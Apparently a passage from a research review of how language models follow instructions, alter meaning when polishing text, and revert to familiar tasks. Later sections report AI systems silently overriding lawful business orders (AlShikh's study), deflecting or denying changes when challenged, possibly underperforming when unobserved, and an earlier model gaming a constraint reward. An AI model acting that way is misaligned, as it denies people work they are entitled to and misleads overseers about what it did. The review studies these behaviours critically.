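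In *Instructions are all you need*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to constraints that a program can't check, such as style. They had a model answer each request with and without a constraint, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Some answers written without the constraint will meet it by accident, so the training labels contain errors. They used the classifier's estimate of whether an answer met the constraint as the reward. Training with this reward and program checks for the other constraints raised IFEval scores by 2.6 to 21.6 points across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

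Supervised fine-tuning helped much less than reinforcement learning in their comparison. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on IFEval from 73.9% to 74.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 78.9%. On CFBench, another test of compliance with constraints, supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score from 47 to 43.

Example answers can still help if they demonstrate the right constraints. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training two coding agents, which must obey system messages that restrict their tools or set an output format. Without explicit training on such rules, the models tended to forget them during reinforcement learning. Over half of the agent tasks earned no reward because the model had broken a rule before anything evaluated its code.

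To remedy this, Poolside generated extra rules suited to each coding task, added them to the system message, and trained on examples in which a model solved the task while obeying them. A judge model split each system message into requirements and scored compliance with each. According to Poolside, the training improved both rule-following and the share of coding problems solved. So obeying rules and doing the task well don't have to conflict if the training examples require both.

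They did conflict when Pyatkin and colleagues rewarded only meeting the constraints. One model had to solve a math problem about the price of flowers while using certain keywords, highlighting parts of its answer and writing at least 972 words. It kept repeating the keywords and never solved the problem. To discourage this, the researchers added a second reward from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. An answer that met constraints gained 1 point if its preference score was high enough and lost 0.5 if it wasn't. The table includes AlpacaEval, in which a judge model rates general answers.

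| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Trained on constraint reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained on both rewards | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The second reward recovered most of the loss in general quality but eliminated nearly all of the improvement on IFBench. These results come from one setting of the two rewards, so a better balance may exist.

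### How far the gains carry

Tülu scored 92.2% on IFEval after training on the same kinds of constraint that IFEval tests, along with 29 new kinds. IFBench is a fairer test of how well the model follows unfamiliar constraints. Training removed about a quarter of Tülu's failures on IFBench, compared with more than half on IFEval. IFBench still overlapped with the training, because the researchers had designed the 29 new kinds to teach skills it also tests, such as counting and copying.

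Smaller differences between training and test constraints also hurt performance. For example, when Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on sentence limits between 20 and 40 and tested it on limits between 1 and 20, it did worse than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, or better. Leaving all length or keyword constraints out of training also lowered IFEval scores noticeably, but leaving out those on capital letters or format had little effect.

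Models trained on several constraints per prompt did better on IFBench than those trained on one. Reasoning before answering also seemed to help. A base Llama model trained to do so scored 54.1% on IFBench, about ten points above the trained Tülu model.

Ren and colleagues saw a similar pattern. On tests with constraints unlike those in training, including agent tasks and long conversations, most gains were under 5 points, and two models each scored slightly lower on one test. The gains are real, but a deployer can't infer from a high IFEval score that a model will follow a new rule.

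The insurer's rule that the model must take the deadline from the attached policy is unlike anything in IFEval. If the insurer has a table of the correct deadlines, it could train the model by rewarding each correct answer. The training set should have as many 14-day cases as 30-day ones, so that a model that ignored the policy would be wrong half the time. This training would still only make the correct number more likely, whereas constrained decoding could rule out any other number.

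## Do models change the meaning of a text when they polish it?

People who ask a model to polish a text usually expect it to keep the meaning, though few say so in the request. Assistants often change the meaning, even when asked only to fix the grammar. They state guesses as facts, make opinions neutral and occasionally reverse an argument. Much of this is *drift*, a systematic shift of outputs away from the specifics of a task and toward what is common, smooth or familiar. It is harder to establish whether fine-tuning causes drift, because most studies of polishing test finished assistants without comparing them to a base model.

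### Essays about money and happiness

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. In the group with access, 28 people wrote most of the essay themselves, including 12 who refused to let the model write any of it. The other 27 relied heavily on the model.

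GPT-4o then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written alone had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone were with theirs. Light users' essays looked much like those written without a model.

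The researchers assigned access at random, but the participants chose how much to use the model. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and their essays might have been neutral anyway. The 68.9% figure also comes from comparing groups of people rather than comparing each essay with its writer's opinion, so it is suggestive evidence that the model changed what people said.

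### Essays revised by their authors and by models

Abdulhai and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem because people and models revised the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received expert comments and revised it. The researchers later gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Their five kinds of request ranged from expanding the essay to making minimal edits or correcting only the grammar.

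To compare the results, the researchers converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short distance, in varied directions. The models moved the essays farther and mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no student's essay. The shifts were largest when the models were asked to complete or expand the essay, but they were still considerable when the models were asked to fix only the grammar.

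The wording also changed in a common direction. When asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. When the students revised, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted the "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the new claim contradicted.

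The experts' comments can't be the main cause of these changes, because the models changed the meaning more when they did not see the comments. The comments could still have prompted some of the changes, since they covered content as well as wording.

A more serious problem is that embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, and used the same family of embeddings to argue that the content survived. The average similarity between a story and its rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Both readings of the embeddings can be right, because a text can stay close to the original overall and still move in a predictable direction. But neither measure is much use for checking a single claim, since swapping "perks"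 and "cons" reverses an argument while leaving nearly every word in place.

Abdulhai and colleagues write that the models frequently changed a student's conclusion, but they support this with examples rather than a count. They have strong evidence that models push essays in a common direction, but weaker evidence about how often models change an essay's argument.

All three models in van Nuenen's study changed 13 features of style in the same direction, for example by using longer words and fewer contractions and first-person pronouns. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32% smaller but did not alter their direction. Editing by hand afterward is also only a partial remedy. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) reports that model drafts that people had edited were still closer in style to model-written text than to unassisted writing.

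Abdulhai and colleagues also studied professional writing, using reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that a detector classified as generated by a model. Scores averaged 4.43 in the generated reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. People were 58% more likely to criticize a paper's clarity, while the generated reviews put more weight on reproducibility and scalability. But models probably wrote almost all of the text in the generated reviews, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about polishing.

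### From "may" to "is"

Changes in how certain a text sounds are easier to count. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five assistants to paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. People often disagree about this, but the judge matched the average human rating better than individual raters typically did.

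Depending on the model, 37.5% to 64% of the paraphrased findings differed in certainty from the original. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. A radiologist had listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature of a scan, and Qwen3-8B presented it as the explanation. Changes could also accumulate, as when Claude 4.5 Haiku made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five in a row. For comparison, Belem and colleagues cite earlier estimates that media coverage inflates about 30% of scientific findings.

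In the insurer's letters, such a change could amount to a promise. If an employee writes that the company may reopen a claim once the customer sends a repair invoice, and the model changes "may" to "will", the customer could reasonably expect the company to reopen it.

A deployer might have a second model check each polished text against the original. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested whether such a check would catch a changed claim. One test passage said a mineral sample held "roughly 1.5 percent water", and the altered version said "exactly". Kaliutau planted this change, so it is not an example of a model's own error.

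The audit used 80 passages, each with one planted change, such as "some streams" changed to "all streams". In one condition, the rest of the passage was left unchanged. In another, Gemma 4 31B reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four models then judged whether each altered passage preserved the meaning of the original. The correct answer was always no, so the table shows how often each judge was wrong.

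| Judge | Planted change only | Surrounding text reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

On passages that a judge had assessed both with and without rewording of the surrounding text, the rewording raised false approvals by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points. The altered sentence was identical in both versions, so the judges were missing or excusing a change they could often catch when the rest of the passage was unchanged. At least once, DeepSeek noticed the change and still approved the passage, describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift".

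That case suggests the judges sometimes lacked a clear standard, which would explain why the checklist worked so well. It listed details to check, such as qualifications, frequency and certainty, with an instruction to reject any passage where these had changed. A deployer can easily add such a list to a prompt. Gemma remained unreliable even with the checklist, perhaps partly because it was judging its own rewrites.

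Because the changes were planted, these percentages don't show how often models make such changes unprompted. Kaliutau's review of 24 of the rewrites gives some indication, since 20 showed a possible further shift in meaning even though Gemma had been told to keep every fact and qualification.

### Can a reader recover what polishing removes?

Polishing a message can remove its anger while keeping its topic. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) asked four open models to polish messages before sending, without changing their meaning. People had already rated these messages for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. Chen and Chen then trained other models to predict the human ratings from the original messages, and tested these "readers" on the polished versions.

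The loss depended heavily on which model polished the text. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% of the tokens. After its polishing, the reader's toxicity scores kept 42% of their original correlation with the human ratings, and the politeness scores kept 67%. Topic and sentiment were almost fully preserved. Qwen3-14B changed 10% of the tokens and preserved at least 94% of every quality. Across all conditions, changing another 10% of the tokens reduced the toxicity signal by about 9.7 points.

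Rewording alone doesn't explain this. When Chen and Chen translated the messages into German and back, 21% of the tokens changed but 92% of the toxicity signal remained. Llama removed features that a copy editor would consider excessive, including profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%. Readers also infer hostility from these features.

A reader who is used to polished text might learn to compensate, for instance by treating a mild complaint as a strong one. To test this, Chen and Chen retrained the reader on polished messages and measured how much of the lost correlation came back:

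share recovered = (retrained − not retrained) / (original text − not retrained)

For toxicity, this was (0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345), or 39%. For politeness, it was 54%. A general-purpose language model recovered only 6% of its own loss on toxicity when told that the text had been polished and asked to judge the original writer. The rest of the lost information was probably no longer in the text. Llama turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which a calm person could have written. A better reader, or a person who knows the sender, might recover somewhat more.

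It is debatable whether this counts as a failure. Many people who ask for help with an angry message want the insults taken out. But others want the recipient to know how angry they are, and asking the models to preserve the exact tone did not reliably work. One model preserved the tone by changing almost nothing, and another changed it anyway.

The loss also matters to whoever receives the messages. An insurer, for example, might rank complaints by hostility to decide which to answer first. Chen and Chen simulated this kind of ranking with half the senders using Llama to polish their messages. The ranking identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6% of those who used Llama.

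### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that preference training might be responsible, since it rewards text that pleases most people, but they did not test this. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific mechanism called *typicality bias*. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so the ratings used to train a model favor typical answers over equally good unusual ones.

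They model the reward for an answer y as

reward(y) = usefulness(y) + α × ln p_base(y) + noise

where p_base(y) is the probability that a base model gives the answer, a stand-in for how typical it is. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for typicality. Preference training usually also includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best the tuned model can then do is

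p_tuned(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ × exp(usefulness(y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose two answers are equally useful, and the base model gives the more typical one a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. If α is five times β, then γ is 6, and tuning raises the probability of the more typical answer to about 0.92 and lowers the other to about 0.08.

To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness score from a dataset of human ratings. The more typical answer still tended to score higher for helpfulness, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model they used to measure typicality. This is good evidence that raters lean toward familiar text. It is less certain that this is a bias, because typical answers may also be clearer, and clarity is part of being helpful.

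Applying this to polishing is an inference that these ratings don't test. A rater who sees only the finished paragraph can't know that the draft said "roughly", so a faithful edit and an unfaithful one can seem equally useful, and the more typical one would then be rated higher. If raters compared every edit with its draft, the usefulness term would be higher for the faithful edit and might outweigh typicality.

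### Where variety disappears

Some studies compare base models with tuned ones. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through each stage of its training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version learned reasoning from the outputs of two other models, and the "Instruct" version learned from broader data.

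| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | −62 points | −38 points |
| After preference training (DPO) | −4 points | −23 points |
| After reinforcement learning | +4 points | −5 points |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

Tuning removed about two thirds of the variety, but not mainly during preference training. Earlier research had often attributed the loss to DPO, a preference-training method. Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that the training data matter at least as much as the method, since both versions went through the same kinds of training. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's variety on average.

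Part of the loss of variety was an improvement, because tuned models gave fewer wrong answers and wrong answers vary a lot. The tuned models' stories were more alike, but they also beat the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety.

A lack of variety doesn't by itself make edits unfaithful, since a good copyeditor might make the same correction 16 times out of 16. Polishing does harm when it makes different drafts similar, whereas Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among answers to the same prompt. Their results make it less surprising that the edits in Abdulhai's study share a common direction, but they don't show that tuning caused it.

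### Common phrasing in the training data

Drift might also come from pre-training, if models learn the most common phrasing in their training text and shift other writing toward it. Research on academic English is consistent with this. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess an author's native language from a paper's abstract. One classifier's accuracy fell from 73% on papers published up to 2015 to 63% on those from 2023 to 2025, and rewriting abstracts with recent language models made the task harder. But most of the historical decline came before ChatGPT, around the time neural machine translation spread. The study also didn't vary the models' training data, so it can't separate the effect of common phrasing in pre-training from the effects of fine-tuning.

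Comparisons of base and tuned models count against the simplest form of this explanation. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had both kinds of model continue the same human-written openings, including news articles and college essays. The best detector flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations as machine-written, but only 9.2% of the base models'. The tuned models also shared fewer and shorter word sequences with a large collection of human text than the base models did. If the tuned models had merely learned the most common phrasing on the web, we would expect them to have at least as much overlap as the base models.

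Fine-tuning data can have common phrasing of its own. Language models' stories often feature a character named Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced this cliché to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This link is more direct than any shown for the essays or the radiology reports.

There is strong evidence that tuning gives models a recognizable style and makes their answers more alike, but the evidence that it makes them change a writer's claims is mostly circumstantial. None of these comparisons had a base model polish a draft, which is difficult because base models don't reliably act on requests. A study could show a base model several pairs of drafts and faithful edits, have it continue the pattern with a new draft, and count how many claims it changed compared with its tuned counterpart.

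### Fine-tuning on a single author

Further fine-tuning can remove the generic style. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading graduate programs and several AI models to write short passages in the style of famous authors. When the models were prompted with instructions and sample passages, expert readers' odds of choosing the AI passage for style were about a sixth of their odds of choosing the human one. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, the experts preferred the AI passage, with an estimated probability of 74% for style and 58% for quality.

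A detector flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as AI-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned passages also contained fewer of the clichés that experts had disliked. Fine-tuning cost a median of $81 per author. So fine-tuning doesn't have to produce a polished, generic voice, and a deployer with enough examples of one writer's work can probably train a model to avoid it.

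These results don't show whether a model tuned this way preserves the claims of a text. Each prompt specified what the passage should contain, but readers judged only style and quality, so a passage that left out a required detail could still have won.

The training data may even have encouraged the tuned model to add details. GPT-4o had written a description of each excerpt from an author's books, and the model learned to produce the excerpt from the description. A description leaves things out, so training rewarded the model for supplying details that weren't in the prompt. That suits fiction, but an insurer wouldn't want invented details in its letters.

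An author's style can also conflict with a text's claims. If a model learned from a writer who rarely hedges, dropping "may" from "the treatment may help" would match that writer's style but overstate the evidence. To test for this, a tester could give a general assistant and an author-tuned model the same factual drafts, then check every number, qualification and conclusion in the edited versions against the drafts.

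## Do models answer a more familiar task than the one they were set?

A model sometimes answers the usual version of a task well even though a stated condition has made this one different. The insurer's 14-day letter is an example, since every sentence in it would be right for a customer with a 30-day deadline. Researchers test for this by changing one condition in a well-known problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Models from 2025 often gave the familiar answer anyway. Some models from late 2026 still depart from clear instructions, though the pull of a familiar task may not be the main reason. In business writing, these departures look more like caution that a developer trained into the model.

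### Rabbits that can't breed

In a classic puzzle, a newborn pair of rabbits matures in a month and then produces another pair every month, and so does each pair born later. The number of pairs runs 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and reaches 144 in the twelfth month. If the first pair is permanently infertile, no rabbits are ever born, and there is still only 1 pair in the twelfth month.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, gave models a version of the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle in which the rabbits are infertile. One reasoning model, trained to write out a long series of steps before answering, rejected the literal reading as "trivial", treated the infertility as temporary and went back to the familiar Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt stated that its puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A model treated this statement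 as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

The full test has 80 altered puzzles, based on ten familiar ones, and 84 altered math problems, based on two sets of competition problems. For the math, a language model proposed 1,100 variants, and the researchers kept only those that were consistent and solvable and had a different answer from the original.

The researchers compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, or the same model with its reasoning mode off and on. A second language model read the start of each response and judged whether it reflected the altered condition. The researchers then calculated how often a model was right when it had apparently understood the altered condition. The table shows results for the puzzles.

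| Model | Took in the condition | Correct | Correct when it took in the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 84% | 68% | 74% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 96% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 (chat model) | 80% | 54% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning model) | 97% | 51% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 89% | 73% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 80% | 53% | 66% |
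| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 94% | 66% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 94% | 66% | 69% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B understood the condition more often but solved only about half as many puzzles as it did with reasoning off, which misreading can't easily explain. Gemini did equally well in both settings, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily cause the problem.

Qwen3-32B also had the mathematical ability. With reasoning on, it solved 85.5% of the original problems in one math set but only 30.6% of the altered ones. Cutting its reasoning off after 2,000 tokens raised the altered score to 42.0% but lowered the original score to 68.0%. Three notes were also tested, each telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the problem as written. The best one raised the altered score to 40.5% without changing the original score, but most of the failures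 remained.

To see where the reasoning went wrong, Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with two worked solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered version. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then fell sharply. In wrong answers, this share grew as the reasoning went on. This would happen if the model gradually drifted toward the familiar solution, but also if it made a single mistake early and kept reasoning from it.

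A model sometimes has good reason to suspect a typo, because people make mistakes when they write unusual conditions. It can say so, or solve the problem as written and mention the doubt. If it solves a different problem, the user gets an answer to a question they didn't ask.

### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they took multiple-choice questions from a standard medical benchmark and replaced the correct option ("Reassurance", in one question) with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was right in 68 of them.

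All six models did worse on the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. The four non-reasoning models each got 18 to 26 fewer answers right, with Llama-3.3-70B dropping the most, from 55 to 29.

The models seem to have carried on with the usual task of picking the most plausible treatment or diagnosis on the list. But the change also made the questions harder, because someone who doesn't see the right answer has to rule out all the other options instead of just recognizing the right one. No doctors took both versions, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the extra difficulty.

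Reasoning models held up best on the medical questions but often did worse than chat models on the altered puzzles. This may be because the tests require different amounts of reasoning. Ruling out several treatments takes many steps, while the puzzle about infertile rabbits takes only one, and any further steps give the model more chances to return to the standard solution.

Nobody appears to have repeated either test on models from 2026, so it is uncertain whether the gap has narrowed. A high score on the same questions wouldn't show that it has, because both tests are more than a year old and newer models may have seen the altered versions in training. If the training data includes the puzzle about infertile rabbits, for example, then "one pair" is a familiar answer too. A fair comparison would need newly altered questions.

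### A plus sign that means minus

Programming tasks can test more cleanly whether a model follows a given rule or falls back on habit, because the rules of a programming language determine exactly what a program produces. Aditya Thimmaiah and colleagues redefined those rules in a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. CosmicAI, an American research institute, summarizes the study in *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning"*.

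In one version of the test, the prompt swapped the meanings of familiar symbols such as "+" and "-". Under the swapped rules, a program containing x = 7 + 2 sets x to 5, but a model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic predicts 9. In the other, symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models rarely encounter, stood for addition, subtraction and other operations. The models had to predict a program's final state, the rules that applied as it ran, and the full sequence of its steps.

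Of 11 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently did well on all three tasks. Even Gemini failed when the programs had nested loops or other complicated structure.

The other ten may have failed for reasons other than habit, since following unfamiliar rules through a long program is hard even when no old meaning interferes. Comparing the two versions helps separate these causes, because a model has no strong habit about what a Caucasian Albanian letter does in a program. If it succeeds with the new letters but fails with the swapped signs, the old meaning of "+" is probably the cause. If it fails about equally on both, it probably can't apply new rules reliably.

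The same issue arises on a smaller scale with the insurer's policies. A policy might define "day" as a business day, and a model could copy that definition correctly into a letter but then calculate the deadline in calendar days.

### One instruction against fifty examples

A familiar pattern can also come from the conversation itself. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, began each conversation with an instruction that applied to every later question, such as to answer "USA". They then inserted 1 to 50 made-up exchanges in which the assistant answered "EU" instead. Finally, they asked a new question and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern.

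They tested 13 models this way. Five of the instructions required a fixed phrase, and the other eight set a task, such as translating into Russian when the earlier answers were all in French. On average across the different numbers of examples, the models followed the fixed-phrase instructions 27% of the time and the task instructions 43% of the time.

Llama 3.3 70B followed the fixed-phrase instructions 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49% and Qwen3 235B 1%. Llama 3.3 is older and weaker than several of the models it beat, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and scores on a hard science test didn't predict which models would follow the instructions.

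One of two features that made an instruction hold better was varied output. In a follow-up with three models, classifying each question as science or humanities went about as badly as repeating a fixed phrase, even though the model had to read the question to classify it. Writing a few sentences of facts on a fixed topic held up at least as well as the other tasks, even though it didn't depend on the question. Camassa and Shiller suspect that identical short answers trigger parts of the model that copy repeated text. This is somewhat reassuring for deployers, since real conversations contain varied answers, but less so for a deadline sentence, which is nearly the same in every letter.

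The other feature was whether the instruction agreed with what the model's developers had trained it to prefer. Models obeyed an instruction always to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time, compared with 18% for "I hate being helpful". Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed instructions that fitted its training 87% of the time and ones that didn't 6% of the time, counting both this pair and a second pair about whether the earth is round or flat.

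Reasoning before answering improved Hermes-4 70B's score from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on tasks. GPT-5.2 improved from 57% to 92% on tasks. On fixed phrases it reached 64%, but the paper gives its starting score as 17% in one place and 10% in another. Sometimes Hermes's reasoning correctly concluded that it should follow the instruction, but its answer still followed the pattern.

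Repetition may not be the whole cause, because the instruction always came first and each added exchange pushed it further back. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that when two instructions conflicted inside realistic text, the model followed the later one more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Adding exchanges that neither follow nor break the instruction would show how much distance alone matters.

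Following the pattern is also not clearly wrong in every case. As with the order that Centaur ignored, the transcript contains a long run of answers that disobey the instruction, and here the user never objected. A model might infer that the instruction no longer applied. That inference is weak when the user has said that the instruction covers every question in the conversation, but it is more reasonable after 50 exchanges than after two.

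### Business drafts changed without notice

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested models on office work rather than puzzles or scripted conversations. It gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful work orders from 12 areas of business, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing an HR policy and updating a company's internal software. A model could follow the order exactly or suggest changes separately from the draft. If it weakened or altered the instruction without saying so, the study counted that as a silent override.

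| Model | Silent overrides | Share of 145 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 20 | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 | 12.4% |
| Average of the other 11 models | about 6 | 4.5% |

The 13 models from other developers averaged 5.8%. The gap was widest in legal work, HR, healthcare operations and finance, where the two Claude models changed 65% to 71% of the orders. The other models changed about 20% of the legal orders and 5% to 7% in the other three areas.

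The shares in the table count missing replies as if no override had occurred. AlShikh also gives rates for usable replies only, 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable, which imply that 11 replies from Opus and 25 from Fable were missing. The table's lower rates are fairer if those were open refusals, because a refusal isn't silent, but the higher rates for usable replies are better if they were technical failures.

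The rates also depend on what a judge counts as weakening an instruction. Changing an agreed 90-day payment term to 30 days clearly weakens it, but adding "subject to applicable law" to an HR policy might not. A stricter or looser standard could change every model's rate, but it could explain so large a gap only if it affected the Claude models in particular. An independent repeat would be useful because AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses and so competes with Anthropic, Claude's developer.

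When AlShikh challenged the Claude models over 65 of the overrides, they admitted to substituting their own judgment in 75.4% of cases. In another 20.0% they deflected, denied the change or kept their caveats. The admissions are weak evidence about the cause. A model may agree with a user because the user presses it over four turns, and Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, argues that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. Models can also be wrong about their own behavior. When Camassa and Shiller asked Llama 3.3 70B to predict whether it would follow its instruction, it predicted that it would 14% of the time but followed the instruction 93% of the time.

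AlShikh's results came out just after a public dispute over whether Claude deliberately spoils some users' work. In *Claude正暗中搞砸用户的工作？* (2026) ("Is Claude secretly ruining users' work?"), the Chinese news outlet 观察者网 reports that Jake Kozloski, the founder of a matchmaking company, complained that Claude had quietly added rules that made the company's attractiveness model ignore stated preferences about skin color. Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied that Anthropic had not trained Claude to sabotage work and that Claude sometimes makes mistakes.

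The tests that 观察者网 describes don't establish sabotage. In one, researchers told Claude that its code would help train another AI model and that no person would check the output. Its success rate at speeding up code initially appeared to fall by 25%, but in a larger follow-up, quality fell by only 7%, which could have been chance. In a separate debugging test, Claude fixed the planted bug in all 81 runs.

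Anthropic has, however, deliberately limited what some models do. In its launch post for Fable 5.2, which Breunig quotes, the company said it took steps during training to limit gains in skills that could speed up AI development. An earlier model, Fable 5, had safeguards in this area that users couldn't see, until criticism led Anthropic to back down. These limits show that a weak result may be a developer's choice, but they concern AI research, so they can't account for a changed HR policy.

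### Habit, trained caution or misreading

A model might change a task for at least three reasons. It may follow the version most frequent in its training. Its developer may have trained it to add cautions or use its own judgment. Or it may have misread the condition. The drafts can look identical, but each cause should produce a different pattern of errors.

Suppose a company's HR policies usually give employees 30 days' notice of shift changes, and a manager asks a model for one policy with 10 days' notice and another with 60. Errors from habit would move both numbers toward 30. Errors from caution would mostly affect the 10-day policy, perhaps by lengthening the notice or adding an exception, because 60 days protects employees better than the usual rule. Errors from misreading should depend on how the request is written. They would be rarer if the number stood alone in a short prompt, and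 they wouldn't consistently favor either 30 days or the employee.

Researchers can also check directly whether a model has understood its instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes a test in which the user asks for the previous response in French, despite a higher-priority instruction to stay in English. The researchers recorded which language the model used and separately asked it whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction. A model that identifies the conflict but still answers in French did not misread the instructions. The check is imperfect because asking about a conflict may draw the model's attention to something it would otherwise have overlooked.

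By these standards, the altered puzzles are fairly good evidence that the models answered from habit. The models mostly registered the altered condition, but in the examples they returned to the standard solution. A judge can mistake repeating a condition for understanding it, so the figures may still include some misreadings.

The silent overrides look more like trained caution. They were most common in law, HR, healthcare and finance, where a careless document can do harm. They also varied greatly between developers. A habit picked up from ordinary business writing would probably appear in most models, since all of them learn from large amounts of it. But these four fields also use a lot of standard wording, so a model that prefers standard clauses could produce some of the same changes. Testing models with requests for unusually safe terms, as well as unusually risky ones, would help settle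 this.

### What the tests imply about fine-tuning

Most of these studies compare finished models, so they can't show whether fine-tuning caused the failures. The non-reasoning models that Jang and colleagues call "base" models are chat models that developers had already fine-tuned. The two Qwen3-32B results come from the same model run in two modes, so the large drop between them reflects how the model worked through the puzzle, not a difference in weights. DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models were trained differently, but their overall puzzle scores were only about three points apart. Bedi and colleagues did not test fine-tuning.

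More direct evidence comes from OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Camassa and Shiller compared the model after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Preference training most increased how often the model followed the instruction instead of the pattern. But the finished model still followed the instruction only 11% of the time on fixed phrases and 22% of the time on tasks.

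*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) also finds that tuned models respond to repetition differently from base models. The models classified words as living or nonliving, and some words appeared twice. When the researchers blanked out the earlier answers, seeing a word again still made base models somewhat more likely to give the expected answer, but it made seven of eight instruction-tuned models less likely to do so. Simple repetition seems to influence models less after instruction tuning.

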